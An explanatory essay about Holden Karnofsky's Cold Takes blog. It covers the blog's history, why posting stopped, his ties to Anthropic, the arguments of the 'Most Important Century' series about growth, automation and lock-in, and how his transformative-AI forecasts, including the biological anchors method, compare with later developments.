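# Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog and the "Most Important Century" series

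## What was Cold Takes, and why did posting stop?

Cold Takes is a blog by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic. It opened on 13 July 2021, and most of its roughly one hundred posts appeared in the first eight months. In its best-known part, the "Most Important Century" series, Karnofsky argues that AI able to automate science and technology could arrive this century. He argues that this could lead to a radically unfamiliar and very long-lasting civilization much sooner than most people expect, and that people alive today still have a chance to shape its character.

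Karnofsky came to AI from charity research. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld, a hedge fund colleague, started GiveWell to find charities with good evidence behind them, such as those that hand out malaria nets. A side project, GiveWell Labs, looked for more speculative ways to give. It grew into Open Philanthropy, which became a separate organization in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Alexander Berger, who was co-chief executive with Karnofsky from 2021, wrote in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024) that under Karnofsky grants grew from single-digit millions of dollars a year to many hundreds of millions. He also wrote that Karnofsky changed his mind about global catastrophic risks and then steered the organization toward working on them.

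Both organizations have close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. Some people in it also accept longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Cold Takes' *About* (2021) calls the blog's subject "avant-garde effective altruism." In Karnofsky's comparison of EA to jazz, giving to global health charities is like Louis Armstrong, where most people start, and his own topics are like the music that outsiders barely recognize as music. His main example of such a topic was transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring the world into a new, qualitatively unfamiliar future.

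### Why Karnofsky wrote the series

Open Philanthropy was betting on the "most important century" hypothesis before outsiders could read a clear account of it. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky said his colleagues were making very large decisions about money and talent based on informal conversations, whiteboard sessions and circulating Google Docs, and skeptics had nothing concrete to evaluate. He thought that was unhealthy. He also said that part of his motive for writing was "unstrategic"; it was driving him crazy that he couldn't point people to one place where someone had written the hypothesis down.

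Research was the first remedy. Around the start of 2019 Open Philanthropy began building a Worldview Investigations team to examine and document the beliefs behind its choice of causes. Joe Carlsmith, who joined then and eventually led the team, recalls its early shorthand for the hypotheses in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025): "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The reports that mattered most for the series were these:

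- Ajeya Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI with her "biological anchors" method, which compares the computation needed to train it with quantities taken from brains and evolution.
- Carlsmith estimated how much computation it takes to match a human brain. He also wrote about the risk from AI systems that seek power.
- Tom Davidson asked whether AI could drive explosive economic growth.
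- David Roodman modeled the long-run path of world output.

The team held itself to a standard from GiveWell. A thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff should still be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or say where it went wrong, much as a donor could check GiveWell's public figures on malaria nets. Carlsmith says the team knew most of the potential audience would never do this, but thought it important that readers could.

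The reports were dense, each covered one piece of the argument, and nobody had explained how the pieces fit together. Karnofsky wrote the series to do that. In the acknowledgements of Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he makes "few-to-no claims to originality". He credits Cotra and Davidson especially, along with Carlsmith, Roodman and Nick Beckstead, and traces a large share of his thinking to Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Because the series is a synthesis, it can't be much stronger than the reports it draws on.

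The funding came before the public case, which is also a reason to wonder whether Karnofsky could easily have concluded that the case was bad. He said he wanted either more attention for the hypothesis or more chances for critics to change his mind. There is some evidence that he meant the second part. In October and November 2021 he published two posts on what he called weak points in his own series, one on how complete the automation would have to be and the other on lock-in, a state in which a civilization's values or rulers become fixed for an extremely long time.

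### Readers, formats and other subjects

Karnofsky's *New blog* (2021), the launch notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that many posts were for people interested in "EA-ish topics" but with no background in them. The blog had no comments section, but longer pieces also went up on the Forum, where readers could discuss them. Companion pieces that assumed more knowledge would appear only on the Forum. Karnofsky promised one long piece and a couple of shorter ones each week for at least the first few months.

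Karnofsky kept to this plan, publishing the eleven main posts of the series weekly from 13 July 2021, except that the last two came out on consecutive days, 14 and 15 September. He wrote most posts at least a month before publishing them, and sometimes much longer. Cold Takes' *First Post* (2021) explains that the blog's name comes from this delay. A "hot take" is an instant opinion, and he tried to publish pieces that would still be worth reading after the wait.

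Karnofsky also released a podcast feed of what he called ["amateur read-throughs"], and the audio of the whole series lasts four hours. The series was available as a printable PDF, as free e-book files and as a Kindle edition for $0.99, the lowest price he could set. An Amazon paperback is dated February 2022. When a Forum reader asked a year later about making the posts into a proper book, Karnofsky called the existing one "quite half-baked" and said he wasn't sure when or whether he would rework it.

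Much of the blog had little or nothing to do with AI, as Cold Takes' *About (+highlights)* shows. In "Where's Today's Beethoven?", Karnofsky asks why the most admired figures in so many arts and sciences lived long ago, even though today's world has far more people and education. In "Has Life Gotten Better?", he tries to chart average quality of life since the dawn of humanity, while most such charts cover a few hundred years. Other posts covered sports, utopias and how to decide what to believe. "Does X cause Y?" describes an in-depth review of the academic evidence on a causal question without naming the question. Karnofsky claimed to have forgotten it, and thought the post applied to most values of X and Y anyway.

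### The conflict of interest

Karnofsky's wife is Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder of Anthropic and sister of Dario Amodei. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, report that Karnofsky and Dario were once roommates, and that the couple lived with Dario during their engagement. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and both Amodeis worked at OpenAI until late 2020, when they left to found Anthropic.

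The issue drew questions in February 2023, when Karnofsky announced that he would take leave to explore working on AI safety directly. He planned to start with safety standards, meaning documented expectations that AI companies will not build or deploy systems that evaluation shows to be too dangerous. Companies would enforce these on themselves at first. Ofer, a commenter on Karnofsky's *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023), pointed out that a recent Cold Takes post had disclosed Amodei's equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Open Philanthropy had generally stopped publishing disclosures of relationships in 2017. Ofer asked how Karnofsky would handle such conflicts from now on, and worried that self-regulation could easily become a way for companies to look responsible and avoid government intervention. Ofer also worried that a conflict of interest would cause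 harm more through bias and self-deception than through conscious reasoning. Another commenter asked how much of the equity was legally pledged to charity.

Karnofsky answered in March that Amodei had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, though the pledge wasn't legally binding, and that she had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. He said he often opened meetings by disclosing the conflict of interest. He thought his role in safety standards might remain advisory, with no formal powers, and said he might decide he couldn't work in the area at all.

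Adam Scholl asked a sharper version of the question a year later, in a comment on Karnofsky's announcement *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024). Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten or so people who stood to lose the most money from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he was doing anything about it, such as turning equity into cash. Karnofsky replied that his wife had no current plan to divest fully. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that selling them would change little because, as the husband of Anthropic's president, he could not claim impartiality even without equity. He added that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the shares.

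That last claim is hard to check. Strict standards could cost Anthropic money, but they could also favor a company that already had a safety policy and a reputation for caution. Karnofsky disclosed more than most people in his position would, but, as he acknowledged, readers still had to decide how much to discount his views. The conflict probably matters more for his later advice on what AI companies should do than for the 2021 series, whose main premises rest on published reports that anyone can challenge. The conflict has grown since then. Karnofsky became an Anthropic employee in January 2025, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October 2026 application to sell shares to the public, lists Daniela Amodei as chairperson of the board as well as president.

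### How posting ended

It is easy to assume that Cold Takes went quiet because its author left Open Philanthropy. The dates don't allow it. He left on 29 April 2024, and regular posting had stopped 14 months earlier, while he was still co-chief executive. The post list on Cold Takes has 103 entries, very unevenly spread:

| Period | Posts | Karnofsky's position |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2021 to 2 March 2022 | 82 | Co-CEO of Open Philanthropy |
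| 9 March to 5 September 2022 | 9 | Co-CEO |
| 29 November 2022 to 28 February 2023 | 11 | Co-CEO, about to go on leave |
| 18 January 2024 | 1 | Director of AI Strategy |

Posting first slowed after March 2022, when Karnofsky told readers in *Programming note* that he had used up much of his backlog and wanted to concentrate for a while on "thorny" questions about how to make the best of the most important century. The rate fell from about two and a half posts a week to one every three weeks.

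Posting then picked up, with eleven posts that winter, all about AI. They cover why AI might turn against people and what companies, governments and individuals could do about it. By the site's estimates, they take about four hours to read in total. The last, on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, went up on 28 February 2023, and Karnofsky's leave began on 8 March.

Karnofsky gave two reasons for the leave. First, he was very concerned that transformative AI could come soon, possibly within the decade. He didn't put the chance above 50%, but it was too high for his comfort, and he thought he might do more good by working on safety directly than by making grants. Second, he had always wanted to help build several organizations and then hand them on, and he had been discussing the prospect of Open Philanthropy without him since 2018. When a reader asked whether he was moving from a marathon to a sprint,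 he said no. He didn't expect to work longer hours, and he was working less than a few years before because he was now a father.

It is fairly safe to infer that Karnofsky stopped blogging because of the leave, though he did not say so. The timing fits, and when he posted again in January 2024, he wrote that he had focused on international standards for AI over the previous year. His dwindling stock of finished drafts probably contributed too. The blog had started with many, but most were gone by 2022, so he had to find time to write new posts alongside everything else he was doing.

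Karnofsky's role changed permanently after the leave. In July 2023 Berger became sole chief executive, and Karnofsky (2023), in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, said he would stay on as Director of AI Strategy and work exclusively on AI. The blog's only post of 2024, *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, mostly lists openings at government bodies, AI companies and testing organizations. He begins by saying he was "no longer prioritizing this blog", though he still expected to post occasionally. Anthropic is among the employers listed, with a footnote on his marriage and his financial interest.

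Karnofsky moved to the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, more to clarify his role than to change his work. By his account, he was hardly involved in grantmaking any more, but people who knew he used to oversee it could easily think he still was. He wanted to get away from the power dynamics of philanthropy, and he thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from clarity about his part in its funding decisions, given who his wife was. He stayed on its board, at least for the time being, and described the Carnegie job as a continuation of what he had been doing for about a year.

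He stayed at Carnegie for less than a year. He joined Anthropic as a "member of technical staff" reporting to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Mathews and Goldman confirmed with the company that his work included its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on managing catastrophic risk as its models grow more capable. In 2023 he had thought he might have to limit himself to advice, but by 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, he was leading development of the policy's third version.

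As of August 2026, the latest post listed on the blog was still the one from January 2024, and the latest dated change was a line Karnofsky added to that post in June 2024. The "About" page still listed him as a visiting scholar at Carnegie. Nothing has replaced the blog, but Karnofsky has continued to write in public. When Anthropic released the new version of its policy in February 2026, he published a long personal commentary, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the Effective Altruism Forum.

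## How does the series argue that this century could be the most important?

In the roadmap to Cold Takes' *"Most important century" series* (2021), Karnofsky says there is a good chance that people will develop technologies this century that end the period in which humans in their present form are "the main force in world events". He says that whatever replaces humans in that role will create highly stable civilizations that populate the whole galaxy for billions of years. The successors might be digital people, who are hypothetical conscious people made of software that could be copied, run at different speeds and reset. They might also be misaligned AI, which pursues its own aims in conflict with what people want. Karnofsky thinks it is very unclear whether the change would be good or bad.

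*Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* explains what is at stake in each part. If humans lose their place and nothing else follows, this is the most important century for humans, because it is their best chance to influence what comes after them. If a galaxy-wide civilization also follows, and enough of its values become fixed this century, this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy.

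### An empty galaxy

*All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* responds to the objection that nobody should expect to live at such a special moment, which Karnofsky says kept him skeptical for years. He argues that the alternatives are strange too. His timeline shows almost 14 billion years with hardly any life in the galaxy, after which life fills it within about 1.4 billion years. Today falls at the start of that expansion. He got the 1.4 billion figure by dividing the distance to the edge of the Milky Way by the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, and thinks it is probably far too high.

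Someone with what Karnofsky calls the "conservative" view might say that all this will happen, but in 500 years, or even 100,000, which would make less than a pixel of difference on the timeline. Someone with the "skeptical" view says it will never happen, perhaps because lasting settlements on other planets are impossible, or because humanity will destroy itself first. Karnofsky gives the skeptical possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%. But he rejects treating them as nearly certain, which would take great confidence about the limits of technology or about what people will choose to do over thousands of years.

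He also draws on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilizations. According to the best analysis he knows of, the most likely explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare. If so, life on Earth has already got through the least likely steps toward spreading through the galaxy. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his view a lot, because whatever had kept those species from spreading would probably stop humans too.

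Spencer Becker-Kahn, who read drafts of the series as a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, criticized this step in an April 2023 EA Forum essay, *The 'Wild' and 'Wacky' Claims of Karnofsky's 'Most Important Century'* (posted under the handle carboniferous_umbraculum). Karnofsky writes that, in the scheme of things, the 100,000-year view and his own are the same. Becker-Kahn asks how that can be, when the title of the series is about one particular century. A commenter replied that people don't reject the 100,000-year view for making the present too special, so they shouldn't reject Karnofsky's for that reason either. That seems to be what Karnofsky meant, and he does say that the slower view lacks the same urgency. But this argument only removes a reason for dismissing his view, and doesn't show why this century would be more important than any other in the next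 thousand centuries.

### A growth rate that can't last

Karnofsky narrows the focus in *This Can't Go On*. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone can remember, so that rate seems normal. He adapts a calculation from Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, to show that it can't be:

- At 2% a year the economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size.
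- A high estimate of the Milky Way's mass is 4.5 × 10¹² suns, at about 2 × 10³⁰ kg each. Dividing by the mass of a hydrogen atom, 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg, gives about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. Hydrogen is the lightest atom, so the true number is lower.
- Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's. Nobody could fetch more atoms from outside the galaxy in that time without traveling faster than light.

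So growth has to slow down, collapse in some catastrophe, or speed up and reach its limits sooner. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years.

Some readers objected that the number of atoms doesn't limit economic value, because people can keep making better things from the same material. Karnofsky replied in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with absurdly generous assumptions. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, that a whole year is made of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person living that year. By his figures, 2% growth would reach that total in 9,150 years. For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those people would need a year about 20 billion times better still. (He counts 3 ×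 10⁸ seconds in a year, which is ten times too many, but correcting this only makes the first date about a century earlier.) He grants that none of this proves endless growth impossible, but asks why anyone would expect a trend that is a couple of hundred years old to last another 10,000.

That seems right, but people can infer very little from it about the next 80 years. Karnofsky knew that a common reaction was "call me in a few thousand years". In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* he answers that he tries to view history as an observer billions of years old would, for whom the current growth rate has only just begun. This supports the claim that the era is unusual, but the break from current growth could come in 2080 or in 5080. Growth could also fade. At 0.2% a year, the economy would be only about 13 million times larger after 8,200 years, and the number of atoms would not limit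 it.

### The loop that AI could restart

Karnofsky uses growth economics to argue for "this century" rather than just "eventually". In *The Duplicator*, he explains that output depends on labor, capital and productivity, and that people raise productivity by having ideas. For most of history, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further, so growth accelerated. This loop broke with the demographic transition, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. Extra output then made people richer but no longer increased the population, and growth settled at a fairly steady rate.

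Karnofsky imagines an economy with the Duplicator, a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies a person. In this economy, 100 people produce 100 units in the first year, every 10 units yield one more copy, and 100 people have enough ideas in a year to raise productivity by 5%. In the second year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, so output rises 15.5% to 115.5. If ideas grow in proportion to the number of people, output grows by about 16.6% and 17.8% in the next two years. The growth rate keeps climbing, and the numbers in Karnofsky's spreadsheet soon got too large for Google Sheets to handle. A version with a constant rate of population growth ran for about a thousand years without that happening.

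Nobody is building a Duplicator, but software is easy to copy. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky argues that digital people could be copied in the same way and would have a larger effect than the Duplicator. They might run thousands or millions of times faster than humans. A digital person could make hundreds of temporary copies to try different approaches to a problem, then keep the most successful. Digital people could also live anywhere computers can run, which would make space much easier to settle.

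Karnofsky expects PASTA to come first. He introduced the term, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* to describe AI that does all the human work of advancing science and technology. With PASTA, more resources would fund more AIs, which would produce more ideas, which would produce more resources. It could also invent digital people, or something equally disruptive, soon afterward. This supports the first part of the thesis, because once software does the inventing and can multiply freely, biological humans are a small part of what drives events.

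The growth theory comes mostly from Tom Davidson's 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Davidson defines explosive growth as the world economy growing more than 30% a year. Karnofsky writes in *A note on historical economic growth* that most of the report's models imply that fully automating both research and the production of goods would cause explosive growth. Karnofsky thinks automating research alone would be enough. Davidson concludes more cautiously that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible, and that economics gives no good reason to rule out transformative AI this century.

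Karnofsky says the models already account for ideas getting harder to find, and that progress still speeds up as long as the number of minds grows faster than this difficulty. In a simple version, technology grows at a rate of *cL*/*A*ᵝ, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, *c* is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *L* stays fixed, growth fades. If better technology supports more researchers, so that *L* rises in line with *A*ᵏ, the growth rate is proportional to *A*ᵏ⁻ᵝ, which rises whenever *k* is greater than β. AI could make *k* much larger than it is for humans, who take twenty years to raise, but nobody knows yet whether it would be large enough to exceed β.

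### Has growth really accelerated before?

Clear historical evidence would make the loop easier to believe in. David Roodman's model fits a curve to past output, and extending that curve gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Roodman says to read this loosely, because the model can't fully accommodate an event as sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

Ben Garfinkel disputed the pattern on the Effective Altruism Forum. The main alternative is that history consists of separate phases, or growth modes, with very slow growth before farming, somewhat faster growth after it, and much faster growth since the Industrial Revolution. On this view, there may never have been one loop that sped up continuously. Karnofsky replied that growth modes lead to a similar conclusion. In a 2000 paper, Hanson had extrapolated from past modes and found that the next could begin within a century and double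 the economy every two weeks or less. Even a "slow" mode that doubled it every two years would last only about forty years if it ran for twenty doublings, which is more than any mode so far. Karnofsky conceded that there are no strong reasons to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern, and that his case would be somewhat weaker without continuous acceleration. That concession is fair, since three modes provide only two transitions to extrapolate from.

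Recent growth seems to weaken Karnofsky's case. A Forum commenter pointed out that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3% a year, and that no earlier run of three doublings showed such a fall. Karnofsky strongly agreed that this mattered. He said that based on economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at "maybe 5-10%", and that evidence about AI itself moves him above 50%. So his argument depends mostly on the AI forecasts, and the economic history mainly shows that an explosion isn't absurd.

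### What if AI automates almost everything?

Karnofsky thought the series' weakest point was its argument about full automation. In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, he asks what happens if AI can do only 99% of the work needed for scientific progress. Perhaps it can propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulators to approve them. The last 1% could then hold everything up. Even AI that could do all of the work might have to wait for slow experiments to finish. He agrees with nearly all of this and says he hasn't shown in detail how AI would get around such bottlenecks.

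Karnofsky replies that extreme automation does not have to cover the whole economy. AI that kept improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough, since each helps to build more of the others. This is plausible, but he acknowledges that it is a sketch.

How much the gap matters depends on its size. If tasks must be done in sequence and machines do 99% of the work instantly, a project can go at most 100 times faster, which would still transform the world. If machines do 80%, the limit is five times. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) study such "weak links", tasks that hold back total output even when others improve quickly. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks in US private business had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the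 growth came from giving machines new tasks, rather than from improving machines at tasks they already did. This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that wider automation would matter a great deal, but it is also a reason to expect the remaining human tasks to slow growth.

### Could anyone fix the future in place?

The second part of the thesis depends on lock-in, meaning that a society stays unchanged for a very long time. Emperors and dictators have often wanted this, but have always failed in the end. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky explains that rulers die, new generations bring new values, governments can't watch everyone, and droughts and other natural events upset rulers' plans. Advanced technology could weaken all of these obstacles. Digital people need not age, and whoever controlled their virtual environment could program it to reset if, say,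 a different party came to power. With enough backup copies, even random errors would not build up over billions of years. He adds that a society that has avoided lock-in can still choose it later, but may never get out if it chooses it even briefly.

Hanson objected that competition would remain, because a government that controls everything at home can still lose a war. Karnofsky says competition might stop mattering if the first to build PASTA gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology and took control, if rival powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if space settlements were easier to defend than to attack. He thinks that even if competition continued, the result could be predictable, with the most aggressive and hardest-working beings filling the galaxy.

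Karnofsky calls his original treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and doesn't want the whole case to depend on it. He also argues that if the future stays open and unpredictable, this century could still be the most important one, because lock-in might have happened then and didn't. This makes the claim very hard to refute, since lock-in, endless competition and lasting freedom would all support it, provided that this century settled which of them came about.

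### The odds

Karnofsky gives probabilities for the thesis in *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* He estimates about a 2/3 chance of transformative AI by 2100. If it is developed, he estimates at least a 1/2 chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he estimates at least a 1/2 chance that their successors can create a stable galaxy-wide civilization.

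| Claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stop being the main force | 2/3 × 1/2 | at least about 33% |
| A stable, galaxy-wide civilization follows | 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 | at least about 17% |

In the same post he sums up his view as a 15–30% chance that the series title is true in at least one of its two senses. A footnote ties these figures to the two claims, so they are two separate estimates, rounded down a little, rather than a range of uncertainty. Both depend proportionally on the AI forecast, so someone who thinks transformative AI is half as likely this century should halve them.

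A skeptic can start from a far lower probability that this century is the most important. In Karnofsky's version of the argument, humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar argument in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, but he emphasized the odds of being among the most influential people.

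Karnofsky says this objection is close to what used to be his own biggest hesitation. He replies that this is clearly not a random century. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive today are among the very first. It also seems reasonable to think that a galaxy-wide civilization will start within the next 1,000 centuries, if it ever does, which gives each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Raising the probability from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 6 requires evidence about two million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Starting from 1 in 1,000, the evidence needs to be only about 200 times more likely. He admits that a burden of proof remains, and adds that this century also has record growth and is very close to the start of AI research.

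Becker-Kahn finds these last points too loose, objecting that Karnofsky never shows how much fast growth should raise the chance of transformative AI. Instead, he shows that the times are unusual and then treats unusual claims as easier to accept. The complaint is fair for fast growth but weaker against the argument about being early, which includes a number and its source.

### Most important by what measure?

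Becker-Kahn mainly objects that the series has no criterion of importance. Showing that one century matters more than all others requires some way to compare them, but Karnofsky instead gives two descriptions of what might happen this century. Becker-Kahn argues that this lets the claim change to suit each argument, and that a reader who finds any part convincing will feel they agree with the whole. He also objects to the style, arguing that calling an idea "wild" and "wacky" in advance makes readers less likely to doubt it, and may attract young people who would like to be living in the most important time.

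Some of this criticism seems too harsh. The claim about humans does contain a rough criterion, since it picks out the century in which people have their last good chance to shape what replaces them, and that can happen only once. One can still argue that an earlier century mattered more because it set the course for this one. Karnofsky answers that the effects of those earlier actions were too chaotic for anyone to have steered. Commenters also pointed out that Becker-Kahn had misapplied a quotation. Karnofsky wrote that his career had taught him to examine strange possibilities "with as much rigor as possible", not that the posts do so. One commenter added that Karnofsky was writing accessible blog posts, not a philosophy paper.

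The criticism is harder to answer where Karnofsky discusses his title. He says he chose the phrase largely as a wake-up call, and that he would still think the general idea "importantly right" if the title turned out to be wrong, for example because something even more remarkable happened five billion years from now. That is reasonable for deciding what to do, since a person who thinks AI could soon end humans' central role has plenty of reason to act whether or not a later century matters more. But if the series can be right even if its title is false, then his actual claim is that this century could be extraordinarily important. He told a Forum reader that he had considered a similar phrase and thought it too weak to get the message across.

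### Growth so far

The world economy still grows by a few percent a year, far below the 30% that Davidson counts as explosive growth. Output per hour in the US has risen by about 2% a year over the long run.

These figures don't test Karnofsky's central claim, which is about AI that does all, or very nearly all, of the work of research. AI in 2026 leaves much of that work to people, and if he is right about bottlenecks, growth could stay close to normal until the last human tasks are automated. Still, Karnofsky acknowledged in 2021 that the lack of any acceleration made him doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. He also noted that in most growth models, growth starts to pick up before automation is complete, as long as automation is faster than it has been in the past. If AI takes over more and more tasks for years while output per hour keeps rising at about 2%, that will be evidence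 against those models, even if people still do some of the work.

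## When did Karnofsky expect transformative AI, and how have the forecasts held up?

In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The 2060 median already looks too late, mainly because AI methods have become more efficient much faster than his most important source assumed.

### Why he didn't extrapolate from how impressive AI looked

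In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Karnofsky argued that nobody knew how to measure AI's capability from year to year, so forecasters couldn't simply plot it and extend the line. AI doesn't pick up skills in the order people do. Computers played superhuman chess by 1997, long before they could reliably tell photos of dogs from photos of cats. AI researchers he knew disagreed about whether the same new result was huge or minor, and he expected experts to disagree about any scale of "impressiveness".

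He looked instead for an underlying quantity that rises steadily, like the temperature of water being heated. Water at 150°F isn't bubbling yet, but someone who knows that it started at 70° and boils at 212° can predict that it will. For AI, he chose the amount of computation that developers can afford to use for training.

Karnofsky mentioned the possibility that AI would first learn to do whatever takes a person one second, then whatever takes ten seconds, and so on. He thought this ordering could be confusing to forecast from, but the evaluation group METR later built its best-known measure on nearly the same idea.

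He also considered expert opinion. In the best survey he knew of, from 2017, 352 AI researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their answers implied about a 20% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, close to his own figures. He gave this little weight because the answers were inconsistent. The median date for machines doing every task was about 2061, but for automating AI research, which is one of those tasks, it was about 2104. Researchers who were asked about automating all occupations gave a median of about 2138.

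In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky conceded that no field of experts studied the question. He agreed with skeptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but he didn't want to wait decades for a field to form. He also thought critics would look for a fatal flaw only once the hypothesis was better known. This second reason is a little convenient, since it would justify spreading the idea whether or not it is true. Still, Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside reviews of its main reports and published most of them, including their disagreements. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, written for a contest that invited criticism of such arguments, found his probabilities reasonable given the reports he cited.

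One of those reports gave lower probabilities than Karnofsky did. It considered only how long people had been trying to build transformative AI and the resources they had put in, and its central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky relied most on biological anchors for his higher figures.

### How biological anchors works

Cotra's method asks what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when someone could afford it. In Karnofsky's summary, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

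1. Estimate the size of the brain. It has about 100 trillion synapses, and the method treats each one as a parameter, an adjustable number inside an AI model. GPT-3, then the largest language model he knew of, had 175 billion.
2. Make the model ten times bigger than that, in case AI is less efficient than a brain.
3. Estimate the training. Models learn by trial and error, so the cost depends on how long each try takes. Learning from one-second tasks is relatively cheap, while learning from tasks that take months of thought is extremely expensive. Cotra gave weight to several possibilities. Her "evolution" anchor assumes that training needs as many computations as all animals in history have performed.
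4. Project hardware prices, algorithmic progress (how much less computation a given result needs each year) and spending.
5. Find the year when each version becomes affordable, and combine the answers into one set of probabilities.

The report arrived at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

A simplified calculation for the expensive end of the range shows how this works. In 2021, training a model ten times the size of a brain on very long tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars ($10¹⁸). Suppose that AI companies can eventually spend $1 trillion ($10¹²) on one model. Training then has to become a million times cheaper. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 1.3 every year. If a dollar also buys 1.3 times as much computation each year (a round number for illustration), the cost falls by a factor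 of 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 a year. At that rate, a millionfold drop takes log(10⁶) / log(1.69), or about 26 years, which gives 2047.

The third step is the hardest to defend, and the technical reviewers argued about it most. Karnofsky thought the report was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive. GPT-3 was a bit smaller than a mouse brain by this measure, yet it already sounded to him like a person talking without thinking very hard. He still kept his own estimates close to Cotra's because he felt that such a strange claim carried a burden of proof. In a later post he said he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most topics he would take that to mean a 60–65% probability, but here he lowered it to 50%.

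### Yudkowsky's attack

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, attacked the whole approach in December 2021. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imaginary dialogue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. It begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. He projected that supercomputers would match this by about 2010 and expected strong AI at about the same time. Such supercomputers arrived in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

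According to Yudkowsky, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the first. Yudkowsky thought that Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with more elaborate numbers, and that whatever method first produced AGI might have nothing to do with her parameters. He also brought up "Platt's Law", the half-joke that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's median did.

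Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report doesn't assume AI will arrive by the route it describes. If an extremely wasteful route becomes affordable in some year, then by that year somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. The calculation therefore gives a "soft upper bound" on the date. He denied that Platt's Law fitted the evidence well, noting that his own median was forty years away and that some people who used the report had medians of fifteen years or less. He also defended Moravec's 1988 guess of 2010 to 2020, arguing that if transformative AI came around 2060, the guess would have been much closer than the usual view that such AI was nowhere near.

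He had already made the argument about bounds in November. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), agreed that the method ignores factors that are almost certain to matter, such as how hard it is to set up the right training tasks. He used it to decide which probabilities he could take seriously:

| Transformative AI by | His estimate | Estimates he could sympathize with |
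|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 2/3 | 1/3 to 90% |

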